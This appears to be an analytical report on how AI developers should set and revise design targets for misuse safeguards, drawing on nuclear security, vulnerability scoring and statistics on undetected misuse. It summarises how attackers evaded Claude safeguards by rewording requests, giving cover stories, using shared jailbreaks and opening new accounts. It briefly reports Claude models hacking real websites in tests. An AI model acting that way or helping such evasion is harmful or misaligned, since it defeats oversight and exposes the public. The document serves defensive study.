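The nuclear dispute returned in June 2026, when the NRC (2026) proposed to drop the rule that each plant have at least ten armed responders and to let plants rely partly or, with its approval, entirely on police or other outside forces. It expects the whole package, which also covers matters such as drug testing, to save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. In the announcement, NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the old rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past" (NRC, 2026). Edwin Lyman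 of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, said in its *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the clear objective was to save reactor owners money. The proposal was apparently not yet final in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major reactor change completed under the same presidential order.

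Under this proposal, reactors would still have to withstand the DBT, but the outcome they must prevent would change. At present, guards have to prevent serious damage to the reactor core. Under the new rule, a plant could choose to show instead that any release of radiation would stay below a set dose. Lyman says this would permit a release worse than the one at Three Mile Island in 1979. A regulator can therefore weaken protection considerably without changing the description of the attacker. An AI developer can do the same by keeping "novices" as its design target but relaxing what counts as dangerous help.

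### Choosing which software flaws to fix

Software teams can't fix every known flaw. The public catalogue listed roughly 300,000 by the end of 2025, and attackers use only a small share. Jacobs and colleagues (2023), who develop the scoring system described below, found evidence that attackers had exploited 12,243 of the 192,035 flaws published by the end of 2022, or about 6%.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a much shorter list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. CISA adds a flaw only if defenders can do something about it and there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it. The list had nearly 1,500 entries at the end of 2025, about 0.5% of all published flaws. When CISA started the list in 2021, it ordered civilian federal agencies to fix the listed flaws by set deadlines, usually within weeks for new ones.

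A list of known attacks always comes too late for the first victims. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is meant to predict attacks before they happen. Every day FIRST, an international association of security teams, publishes an estimate of the chance that someone will be seen exploiting each flaw in the next 30 days. A statistical model produces the estimates from features such as the type of flaw, the product it affects and whether anyone has published code to exploit it.

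FIRST compared this with the older habit of fixing whichever flaws have high severity scores. These scores rate how bad a flaw is, much as the draft jailbreak severity scale does for jailbreaks. The comparison used about 139,000 flaws and the exploitation seen in October 2023.

| Rule | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of those fixed that attackers used | Share of used flaws that were fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
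| Severity of 7 or more out of 10 | 57% | 4% | 82% |
| EPSS of 10% or more | 2.7% | 65% | 63% |

The EPSS rule takes about a twentieth of the work and catches about three quarters as many of the flaws that attackers used. It misses more than a third of all the flaws attackers used, which may be acceptable for a company that can recover from a break-in.

Suppose a team has time to fix one of two flaws this week (all the figures are invented). Flaw A has a severity of 9.8 and an EPSS score of 0.2%, and a break-in through it would cost the company $2 million. Flaw B has a severity of 7.2 and an EPSS score of 40%, and a break-in through it would cost $200,000. EPSS gives the chance that attackers use a flaw against anyone, so the team also needs the chance that they reach this company, say 5% for both flaws. The expected loss is 0.002 × 0.05 × $2 million = $200 for A and 0.4 × 0.05 × $200,000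 = $4,000 for B. The team should fix B first, even though A is more severe and a break-in through it would cost more. The case for fixing B first would be stronger if B were in CISA's catalogue.

The answer reverses once a break-in through A would cost more than $40 million. A large enough harm ranks first even if its probability is tiny, and the ranking then depends on whether that probability is 0.2% or 0.002%. Counting past attacks is least reliable for telling these apart, because so few such attacks have happened.

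### Attacks that don't happen

Most people ignore a lot of security advice and come to little harm. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) tries to explain why. It cites estimates that fewer than 5% of internet users have an account hijacked each year, although weak and reused passwords are widespread.

The usual model has one attacker who tries everything against one victim, so the victim is only as safe as the weakest defence. With two billion users and far fewer attackers, that can't be everyone's situation. In Florêncio and Herley's model, an attacker goes after a whole population for money and needs the average attack to pay:

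expected profit = (1 − *s*) × (sum over all users of *p* × *G*) − *C*

Here *s* is the chance that a bank or other company stops the fraud, *p* is the chance that a given user falls for the attack, *G* is what the attacker gains from that user, and *C* is the cost of attacking all users. An attack that always works on some users can still lose money.

One of their examples is guessing a password from the name of someone's dog. Suppose it costs $1 to find out each dog's name, the name opens one account in 1,000, each opened account yields $200, and banks stop half the thefts. An attacker who targets a million people spends $1 million and gets $100,000.

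Herley argues in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* that attacks that take effort for every target are profitable only if the attacker can tell good targets from bad ones. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to make money, the attacker has to find a visible feature that is 500 times as common among the good targets. Turning access into money is also hard, because banks can reverse most transfers. Herley concludes that defenders can neglect some attacks, chiefly those that need individual effort, have few good targets and are hard to profit from.

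AI weakens part of this protection. If a language model brings the cost of finding a dog's name down to five cents, the attacker in the example spends $50,000 to get $100,000, and an attack that defenders could safely ignore becomes profitable. Long personal conversations with victims used to be expensive too, but the Chinese studio behind the fake dating profiles automated them with Claude. AI does less to help attackers get the money out. That may be one reason why a study by Ben Collier, Jack Hughes and Daniel Thomas, described in the blog post *The Sutton effect*, found that AI-written code had so far made little difference to the cybercrime business.

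Florêncio and Herley also acknowledge that their model leaves out attackers motivated by revenge, curiosity or fame, and the patient, well-funded intruders known as advanced persistent threats. A terrorist doesn't need the average attack to make a profit, so the lack of profitable attacks is no reason to worry less about biological attacks.

### Claims that no observation can refute

Herley's *Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016) makes the more general complaint that no observation can show that a system is secure. A break-in shows that a system is insecure, but years without one might mean that nobody tried, or that nobody noticed. The claim that a system is insecure without a certain defence therefore can't be disproved, because that would take a system that lacks the defence and is known to be secure. New attacks can justify adding defences, but no observation can justify removing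 one, just as an AI developer may raise its design target but never lower it.

Herley's criticism seems right about vague claims, and people can usually act on it by restating those claims so that evidence can count against them. For example, they can replace "this flaw is dangerous," which no test could disprove, with "attackers have a 40% chance of using this flaw within 30 days." That forecast would fail if attackers used only about a tenth of the flaws with that score. Mock attacks on nuclear plants also make security claims testable, by specifying the attacker in advance.

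Philosophers of science have long doubted that refutation by observation is the only test of a good theory. *Practicing a Science of Security* (Spring, Moore and Pym, 2017) makes this point about computer security, arguing that researchers can also learn by working out the mechanisms behind what they see. An engineer who understands a lock, for example, can often explain how it will fail before any burglar has tried it. This is a fair defence of worst-case design where the mechanism is well understood, but how a would-be poisoner would use a chatbot is much less clear than how a lock works.

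Another reply is that defenders need to prepare for a catastrophe before the first one happens, but that doesn't help anyone choose between two expensive defences.

In practice, regulators do remove defences. The NRC's commissioners dropped weapons in 2003, and its 2026 proposal would drop many more. The NRC justified both changes mostly by appealing to what was reasonable or to unnecessary burden, and cited no observation that terrorists had become weaker. This is roughly what Herley's argument would predict.

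### Which AI harms resemble which

Biological weapons are the closest match to nuclear sabotage, because attempts are rare and one success could be catastrophic. A developer has too few cases to estimate how often attacks occur, so it has to reason, as the NRC's specialists did, from what similar attackers have managed to do elsewhere. A written description of the attacker would also improve on the present frameworks, particularly if it specified how many hours, how much money and how many accounts the attacker has, and if someone outside the product team wrote it.

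Scams, influence campaigns, distillation and most hacking are more like the attacks that software patching defends against. The attackers come back constantly and lose little when they fail, and developers see enough of them to learn which methods are in use. A developer could rank jailbreaks by how likely people are to use them in the next month, but this would require shared data. EPSS works because many companies report what they detect, and anyone can read CISA's list. There is no comparable public record of the jailbreaks people use for real misuse, and each AI company sees mainly its own customers.

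State attacks on power grids or hospitals fall between the nuclear and software cases. Intrusions are common enough to measure how often they happen, but the most damaging kind is rare, and the intruders are the patient attackers that Florêncio and Herley left out. An AI developer could decide which techniques to monitor based on how often each is used, and still set the strength of its access controls by judgement.

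### Speed and copying

Neither method is well suited to how fast AI changes. After the NRC revised the DBT in April 2003, plants had eighteen months to put new security in place. The commissioners also wanted a period without major changes so plants could adjust. Fable 5.1 followed Fable 5 by less than three months, so a DBT written for one AI model could be out of date before anyone had finished testing against it.

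EPSS is updated daily, but it is trained on flaws that attackers have used before, so its estimates still depend on the future resembling the past. If a new AI model makes a whole type of flaw easy to exploit, the scores will be too low until enough attacks occur to correct them. EPSS also gives no score to unpublished flaws, such as the ones the Chinese-speaking group was finding with Claude.

Copying is a bigger problem for the nuclear method than for patching. A design basis threat (DBT) can usefully specify the number of attackers because a group that overran one power station would not give other groups the people, weapons and training to overrun another. A shared jailbreak does equip others, so a description of the attacker would have to cover both the person who finds the jailbreak and everyone who might receive it.

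Software defenders already deal with copying, because exploit code also spreads within hours. The developer of a hosted model can respond faster than a software maker, because it can block a jailbreak for all its users at once instead of waiting for each customer to install a fix. Developers can't do this for models that people have already downloaded. Even on a hosted model, a block that comes a day after a jailbreak is published may be too late to stop someone who needs only a few answers about a weapon.

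## Which observations should change the design target

Nuclear regulators describe their attacker in a design basis threat, and software teams can rank flaws by EPSS score, but AI developers have no agreed way to turn observed misuse into a design target. They need a method that also works when they have observed no misuse, because in biology they usually have very little evidence.

### The cases side by side

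The table includes authorised testers as well as real attackers, because developers use both when they decide how strong a safeguard should be.

| Case | Skill | Resources | Persistence | Effect of the safeguard | What stayed unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese influence operator | Ordinary propaganda work | State programme | Back about two weeks after a refusal | Campaign went ahead anyway | What replaced ChatGPT |
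| Iranian article writers | Ordinary propaganda work | VPNs, false identities | About 15 months | Country block failed | What they did after the ban |
| 832 banned Claude accounts | Mixed | Mostly unknown | Unknown | Accounts banned | Attackers missed, requests refused |
| Extortionist of 2025 | Practised hacker | One person | About a month | Claude accepted a cover story | What victims paid |
| GTG-1002 | State-sponsored hackers | Custom software, many accounts | Weeks | Bans came after several break-ins | Results without Claude |
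| European hacktivist | Uncertain | One person, stolen keys | A month | At least 14 break-ins | How much skill Claude supplied |
| GTG-50020 | Experienced criminal | Stolen keys | More than a dozen routes tried | Access controls held | Whether others got in |
| Companies copying Claude | AI engineers | Company budgets, thousands of accounts | Months, despite bans | Some switched models, most carried on | Copying that Anthropic missed |
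| Biology researchers | Trained scientists | Laboratories, some state links | Weeks or more; one back days after a ban | Blocked some work, allowed the rest | Intent |
| Kriminal's customers | Little needed | $12.99 to $99 a month | About eight messages each, by the seller's count | Seller's jailbreak got past it | Whether the answers were useful |
| Amazon's researchers | Professional | Large company | Not published | A three-word request got past it | Whether it works on harder flaws |
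| UK institute's experts | Specialist jailbreakers | Salaried team | Minutes to hours | Every tested system failed | How a novice would do |

Most of the real attackers found another way to get what a safeguard blocked. They opened new accounts after bans, and when a model refused a request, they reworded it, split it up or took it to another model. GTG-50020 is the clearest exception, because the actor wanted one particular unreleased model and had no substitute for it. Skill varied widely and made less difference than one might expect, as it did among the 832 banned accounts.

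The attackers differed most in what they risked by failing. The companies copying Claude risked very little, while a would-be poisoner could go to prison. Anthropic could watch what the hackers did and judge the biologists' training, but it couldn't tell what the hackers would have achieved without Claude or what the biologists intended.

Combining the strongest entry in each column gives an attacker with a virologist's training, an AI company's patience and a terrorist's aims. No case on record has all three. A state weapons programme plausibly could have all three, so the combination is a fair design target for a safeguard meant to stop one. That target makes much less sense for a safeguard against a lone attacker, since anyone with years of funding and thousands of accounts is not acting alone.

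### What zero detections can rule out

Suppose a developer checks *n* accounts chosen at random and finds no misuse. If a share *p* of accounts were misused, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were higher, the check would have found at least one misused account more than 95% of the time.

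If the developer notices only a share *d* of the misuse it looks at, the bound rises to 3/(*n* × *d*). With a million accounts and a detection rate of 20%, the bound is 15 per million. A service with 100 million accounts could then have as many as 1,500 unnoticed attackers. These numbers are illustrative, because no developer has published its detection rate.

The formula assumes that the accounts are a random sample, that each attacker has one account, and that the developer is equally likely to notice every attacker. The last assumption is the least realistic. If monitoring catches 20% of careless attackers but only 1% of careful ones, the bound for careful attackers is 300 per million.

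A developer that finds no misuse under either a strict safeguard or a loose one can't tell which works better. Researchers who study how often models misbehave have the same problem. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), 2,000 test runs per model typically produced no failure. That puts the failure rate below about 0.15%, but the researchers couldn't tell whether extra training had made failures rarer.

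Investigators may also need to see something several times before they recognise it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) assumes that reviewers reliably notice a new kind of model behaviour only if it appears at least ten times in the sample. A behaviour has a 95% chance of appearing that often when its expected count is about 16, so the bound becomes roughly 16/*n* instead of 3/*n*. In the example with a million accounts and 20% detection, the bound rises from 15 per million to nearly 80. The higher figure may be closer to threat investigators' situation, because they often find campaigns through repeated patterns.

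### How much silence should change a belief

The upper bound doesn't account for what the developer believed before it looked. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a skilled attacker is using its model, and its monitoring would catch such an attacker 10% of the time. The monitoring then finds nothing.

If 200 of 1,000 developers in this position have an attacker and monitoring misses 180 of those attackers, then 980 developers see nothing: those 180 and the 800 without an attacker. About 18% of the developers who see nothing therefore have an attacker, so seeing nothing lowers the estimated chance of an attacker only from 20% to 18%. If monitoring caught 90% of such attackers, it would miss only 20, and the estimate would fall to 20 in 820, or about 2%.

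All these numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that monitoring never raises a false alarm and that the developer knows its own detection rate. If the developer instead thinks detection rates of 10% and 90% are equally likely, the belief falls only to 11%. In that case, if an attacker is present but unnoticed, there is a 90% chance that the detection rate is 10%.

A longer period without a detection is evidence against an attacker being present only if the monitoring could detect that attacker. If the attacker would face an independent 10% chance of detection each month, a year without a detection lowers the estimated probability that they are present from 20% to about 7%. If the attacker works in a way the monitoring can't detect at all, twelve months without a detection provide no more evidence than one.

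### Eleven months without filters

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's biology classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, and Anthropic had to go back and check that period in 2026. About 50,000 people had access and made around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors couldn't have screened out even an attacker with basic training.

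Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-team exercises, which left 62. Staff read all 62 and a random 30 of the red-team transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse.

This evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of exchanges. One attacker would have produced many exchanges, so the better value for *n* is the 50,000 people. If the review would have caught half of all attackers, finding none is still compatible with about six among the 50,000. The contractors were also paid workers who mostly had short conversations, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how people who seek help with a weapon would behave.

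The review was weakest on the red-team transcripts, the group most likely to include an attacker's questions. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job with one of its vendors. Nobody read most of the 378 transcripts in this group. The review found nothing concerning in a random sample of 30, but the full set could still contain about 35 concerning transcripts. Reading the rest would have taken some days of staff time and removed most of that doubt.

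Anthropic nevertheless wrote that the discovery made other unknown gaps more likely, and it sensibly raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". It had found no new attacker, but it had learned that its detection rate was lower than it thought, so the lack of detections was less reassuring than before.

The original assessment had depended partly on Anthropic not having found jailbreaks or misuse. In its February 2026 risk report, the company said it knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak for its biology classifiers, and that the firms it paid to search private forums had found none either. It acknowledged that it couldn't tell whether private forums contained no jailbreaks or the searchers had failed to reach the right forums. It had also given less priority to reviewing past conversations, because it hadn't found the results useful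 enough to act on. That may have been a reasonable use of staff, but it made a lack of detected misuse less informative.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts more generally that Anthropic would notice a serious problem. Mowshowitz cites 141,006 test runs in which Claude models had unintended internet access, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records. Those incidents involved model behaviour, so they don't show how many human attackers Anthropic misses, but they are a good reason for a developer to measure its detection rate before relying on it.

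A developer can measure that rate by having testers misuse the model without telling the investigators, then counting how many of the testers the investigators find. The result applies only to attackers who behave like the testers. If the developer kept old conversations, running new detection tools on them can also reveal misuse it missed at the time.

### From red-team hours to yearly risk

When attacks are too rare to count, a developer can estimate how much harder a safeguard makes them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how this could work. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The attacker in this one has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, a more precise design target than any in the companies' frameworks. In the paper, an "attempt" means more than two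 weeks spent trying to cause large-scale harm in one particular way.

The developer first asks specialists to write a set of harmful requests that such a person would need answered. Red-teamers then try to get the answers, and the developer records how many requests each red-teamer gets answered per hour spent evading the safeguards. Constant bans would interrupt this work, so instead of banning red-teamers, the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty to their score. A separate team works out how long it really takes to get a new account.

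The model then needs estimates of how many people make an attempt each year (*a*), how much damage a success causes (*D*), how long people keep trying, and how likely they are to succeed after a given time. The expected yearly harm is *a* × *D* × the average chance of success. Safeguards lower that average by using up the attacker's time. If *r* requests would take a time *t* on an unguarded model, and evading the safeguards for those requests takes a further *E*(*r*), then

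chance of success with safeguards after *t* + *E*(*r*) = chance without safeguards after *t*

The invented example below assumes that evading the safeguards doubles the time everything takes. Someone who works for twelve months therefore gets only as far as they would in six months with an unguarded model.

| How long the attacker keeps trying | Share of attackers | Success without the model | Success with the unguarded model | Success with the guarded model |
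|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.1% | 4% | 1% |
| 12 months | 20% | 2% | 20% | 10% |
| Average | | 0.43% | 5.45% | 2.35% |

The model's contribution to risk is the difference from the column without the model. Here the safeguards cut that contribution from about 5 percentage points to about 1.9. A developer would multiply the contribution by *a* and *D* and compare the result with the level of risk it had decided to accept.

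Clymer and colleagues also plan for the possibility that the safeguards fail after release. Red-teamers keep searching for weaknesses, and they can buy jailbreaks on the black market as an attacker would. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. In a simulation with example figures, the risk took three months to exceed the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was enough.

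### The weakest inputs

Red-teamers can measure how long it takes to evade a safeguard, and Davies, who also worked on the safety case, has since presented such measurements. But experts use their judgement to estimate the number of attempts, the damage and the time people are willing to spend, and changing these estimates can matter more than changing the safeguard.

In the invented example, the most persistent fifth of attackers account for about 85% of the remaining successes. If only a quarter of them persisted for a year and the rest gave up after a month, the average chance of success with the guarded model would fall from 2.35% to about 0.9%. There is hardly any evidence about how long would-be poisoners keep trying, and the companies that copied Claude are a poor guide.

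The number of attempts is almost as uncertain. Historical counts of biological events range from one every 18 months to about four a year, and the choice of count would change the estimated risk sixfold. Many of those events were threats or quickly abandoned plots, which wouldn't count as attempts.

The model also depends on six simplifying assumptions, some of which Clymer and colleagues say are false, though they think a developer can make them all err on the side of caution:

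- Nobody succeeds in less than two weeks.
- The number of attempts is fixed and spread evenly over the year.
- Attempts are independent of each other.
- AI affects the risk only by saving the attacker time.
- Attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would with an unguarded model.
- They need a fixed number of answers a day.

Several of these fit the observed cases badly. A shared jailbreak helps many attackers at once, so their attempts aren't independent. Automation makes attacks easier, which probably means more people will try. Zhipu's staff took their requests to other models instead of spending more time evading Fable's safeguards. The example also assumes identity checks as strict as those of the US government's login service, but a reseller's customer today may not notice a ban.

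The month allowed for a response looks optimistic for some harms. Anthropic reported in February that fixing privately discovered jailbreaks had taken longer than it hoped. Some of the ShinyHunters break-ins took only hours. Clymer and colleagues accept that their approach is hard to justify when a few requests can do significant harm or when the harm comes quickly, so it suits slow biological projects better than hacking.

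The choice of baseline can change the assistant's measured contribution to risk without making anyone safer. The risk model compares a world with the assistant to one without it, and the world without it now includes other companies' models. If a less guarded competitor raised the success rate in the first column from 0.43% to 2%, the guarded model's measured contribution would fall by about four fifths. To address this, Anthropic's February report also estimates what the risk would be if every developer behaved as Anthropic does.

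Later research has improved some of the inputs. Timm and colleagues break down their cost estimates by field, such as biology or hacking. These estimates could replace some of the guesswork about what an attacker with $30,000 can afford, at least for simple automated attacks. They also point out that a model with ten working jailbreaks is less exposed if all ten are versions of one idea than if they exploit ten separate weaknesses.

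Anthropic's February report relied partly on jailbreaks making a model less capable, based on limited testing. But *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models and found that stronger models lost less capability. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in Anthropic's report, lost very little under nearly all of them when it had the most time to think. The test used harmless biology questions, and results might differ for dangerous requests. Even so, a developer should now have to show that a jailbreak makes a model's answers worse before lowering its risk estimate for that reason.

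*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates three effects of AI instead of assuming that it only saves time. Attacks may succeed more often, attackers may launch more of them, and they may be able to target larger and better-defended victims. This fits the hacking cases better, since AI mainly helped the hacktivist launch more attacks. But the estimates still depend on experts' judgments of how a model's test scores would change each effect.

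Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters, and they warn that an overly cautious version would raise repeated false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. The model is probably most useful for showing which assumption affects the result most. If that is the number of attackers who persist for a year, a developer knows to research it next. The UK AI Security Institute, which helped develop the method, says developers may need to keep revisiting the assumptions as threats change.

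### Sorting the observations

An observation should change the design target only if it would be more likely with one kind of attacker than with another, and it should change only the part of the target it concerns. Evidence that attackers are patient, for example, shouldn't change the level of skill the target assumes.

| Observation | Direction | What it should change |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers return after bans | Towards the worst case | Assumed persistence and number of accounts |
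| Attackers probe systematically | Towards the worst case | Assume they will find the best available method |
| Expert methods reach novices | Towards the worst case | Assumed jailbreaking or hacking ability of a novice |
| A new model is much more capable | Towards the worst case | How much weight older cases get |
| Weaker tools give the same output | Away from the worst case | Protection for that output only |
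| No misuse found, with measured detection | Away from the worst case | Assumed number of attackers like those in the test |
| Attackers move to another model | Ambiguous | Depends on where they went and what they still lack |
| Riskier accounts among those caught | Ambiguous | Little, until the developer separates better detection from worse attackers |

Returning after a ban is good evidence of determination only if returning takes some effort. Suppose 5% of banned users are determined attackers, and 80% of them come back compared with 20% of everyone else. About 17% of those who return are determined attackers, more than three times the original share. But if a reseller automatically replaces every customer's account, everyone returns and the share stays at 5%, so a customer's return is evidence of almost nothing about that customer. The Alibaba campaign's pool of spare accounts is strong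 evidence of planning.

Systematic probing, such as sending 12,000 test requests, should influence the design target more because few people do it by accident or out of boredom. A developer that sees such probing should test its safeguards against the best method an attacker could find.

When expert methods spread, the design target should be a novice who has a professional's jailbreak but not a professional's knowledge of biology. Kriminal's customers got such a jailbreak with a subscription, and Anthropic found that hackers can now download software much like GTG-1002's. A developer that still tests its safeguards with novices typing their own prompts is testing against an attacker who may no longer be typical.

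A jump in capability, such as Astra's, makes older evidence less relevant even if attackers haven't changed. The developer can no longer assume that the earlier lack of harm applies to the new model, though it doesn't have to assume that every attacker is now an expert.

Blocking what an attacker can easily get elsewhere adds little protection. Anthropic already applies this principle to Fable 5, aiming to stop it from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find and to let it find more of the others. Models have to be compared on tasks of the same difficulty, so the tests that followed Amazon's report support a weaker safeguard only for flaws as easy to find as those in the report.

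Tests in which people fail even with an unguarded model can also support a weaker target. In one trial in Anthropic's February report, participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, compared with 25% for those with only the internet, and all of them made critical mistakes. The ratio of about 2.5 was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8. But the score was uncertain by 13 points either way, so the ratio could have been from 2 to 3, and Anthropic gave the model its stronger safeguards regardless. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) warns that the results of such trials depend on who takes part, how long they have and which tasks they get. Two days is also short compared with the months a real project would probably take.

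Displacement is harder to interpret because it is evidence of both deterrence and motive. Zhipu's staff left Fable because of its safeguards, which is a success for those safeguards, but they left to get the same abilities elsewhere. If 100 attackers disappear after a developer blocks them, perhaps 60 have given up, 30 have changed models and 10 have learned to hide, but all 100 look the same to the developer.

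*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the cost of jailbreaking differs greatly between companies, so moving to another company's model is often an attacker's obvious choice. When attackers leave, the developer has reason to ask which of its model's abilities have no substitute, because attackers who need those will come back. Their departure is therefore not a reason to weaken its safeguards. Sharing information about the attackers with the company they moved to would also do more good than further improving a safeguard they no longer face.

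In *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, McPhillips notes concealment in the biology cases. Concealment is also ambiguous, because honest scientists can have reasons for it. A developer could learn more by offering users a legitimate way to apply for access and seeing whether they still hide their purpose.

### Different rules for common and catastrophic harms

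Developers can learn about common harms by counting them. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one account in 10,000 runs a scam, reviewers would need to check 30,000 random accounts and find no scams, or 60,000 if they miss half of the scams. They could do that in a few weeks and repeat it after every change to the safeguards. If a change is a mistake, some people lose money before the developer reverses it.

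The same method doesn't work for catastrophes. To show from a clean record alone that the yearly chance of one is below 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 years without a catastrophe, even if it detected everything. Anthropic's February report gives a related reason for acting early in biology: rare catastrophes offer few warning signs, so a developer can't improve its safeguards by learning from each attack.

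Comparing costs and benefits supports the same conclusion. Suppose a stricter scam filter would wrongly block 100,000 more requests a month, each costing an honest user about a dollar in lost time, and would prevent 50 frauds of $1,000 each. The change would cost $100,000 a month to save $50,000, so the developer should leave the filter as it is. It can check both figures later and revise the decision. Now suppose a stricter biology classifier would reduce the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar epidemic from 0.02% to 0.01%. That reduction is worth $100 million a year. If the true chances were a tenth of those, it would be worth $10 million a year, and monitoring could not show which figure is right.

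For scams, influence campaigns and most hacking, a developer should set its design target from recent cases, as software teams do with EPSS, and raise or lower it as the cases change. Guru and colleagues describe Anthropic doing something like this when it extended its detection tools to the techniques most common among its highest-risk accounts. The main danger is that a developer only gets better at finding the kinds of attackers it already catches, so it should spend some effort on random checks.

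For catastrophic harms, the design target should be based on what the model can do and on the strongest attacker who could plausibly use it. A single credible sign, such as a test in which the model helps experts, can be enough to raise the target. Lowering it should require evidence that doesn't depend on attackers revealing themselves, such as results showing that weaker tools do equally well on hard tasks, or a measured detection rate for the kind of attacker in question.

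This doesn't justify blocking everything. In February, Anthropic had not extended its strong biology safeguards to all the research that might contribute to new weapons. It said that doing so could seriously harm beneficial science, and that it wasn't clear any way of reaching very low risk would be worth the harm to society. By June, it had a more capable model and had blocked nearly all biology for the public. Both decisions are defensible, but they involved a judgement about how much research to give up, which no observation of attackers could have settled.

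A developer can also change its target by rewording its rules. The Next Web reported that in August Anthropic changed its threshold for new weapons from AI that can "significantly help" attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic accepted that its models might already meet the old threshold, but said they did not meet the new one. Mowshowitz thinks developers should be able to relax a rule when they have good evidence, since otherwise they would never dare to write a strict one. But he thinks the bar for doing so should be much higher than it is now, especially when a model is about to cross the threshold.

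Changes to the design target would be easier to trust if developers stated the conditions for them in advance. A developer might announce, for example, that it will allow a category of biology requests once two downloadable models answer them equally well in a blind test by outside experts, and block the category again if a later model does clearly better. It could also promise to relax a monitoring rule only after investigators have found at least 80% of a set of planted attackers. People could then debate the exact numbers before anyone knew which ones would suit the company.
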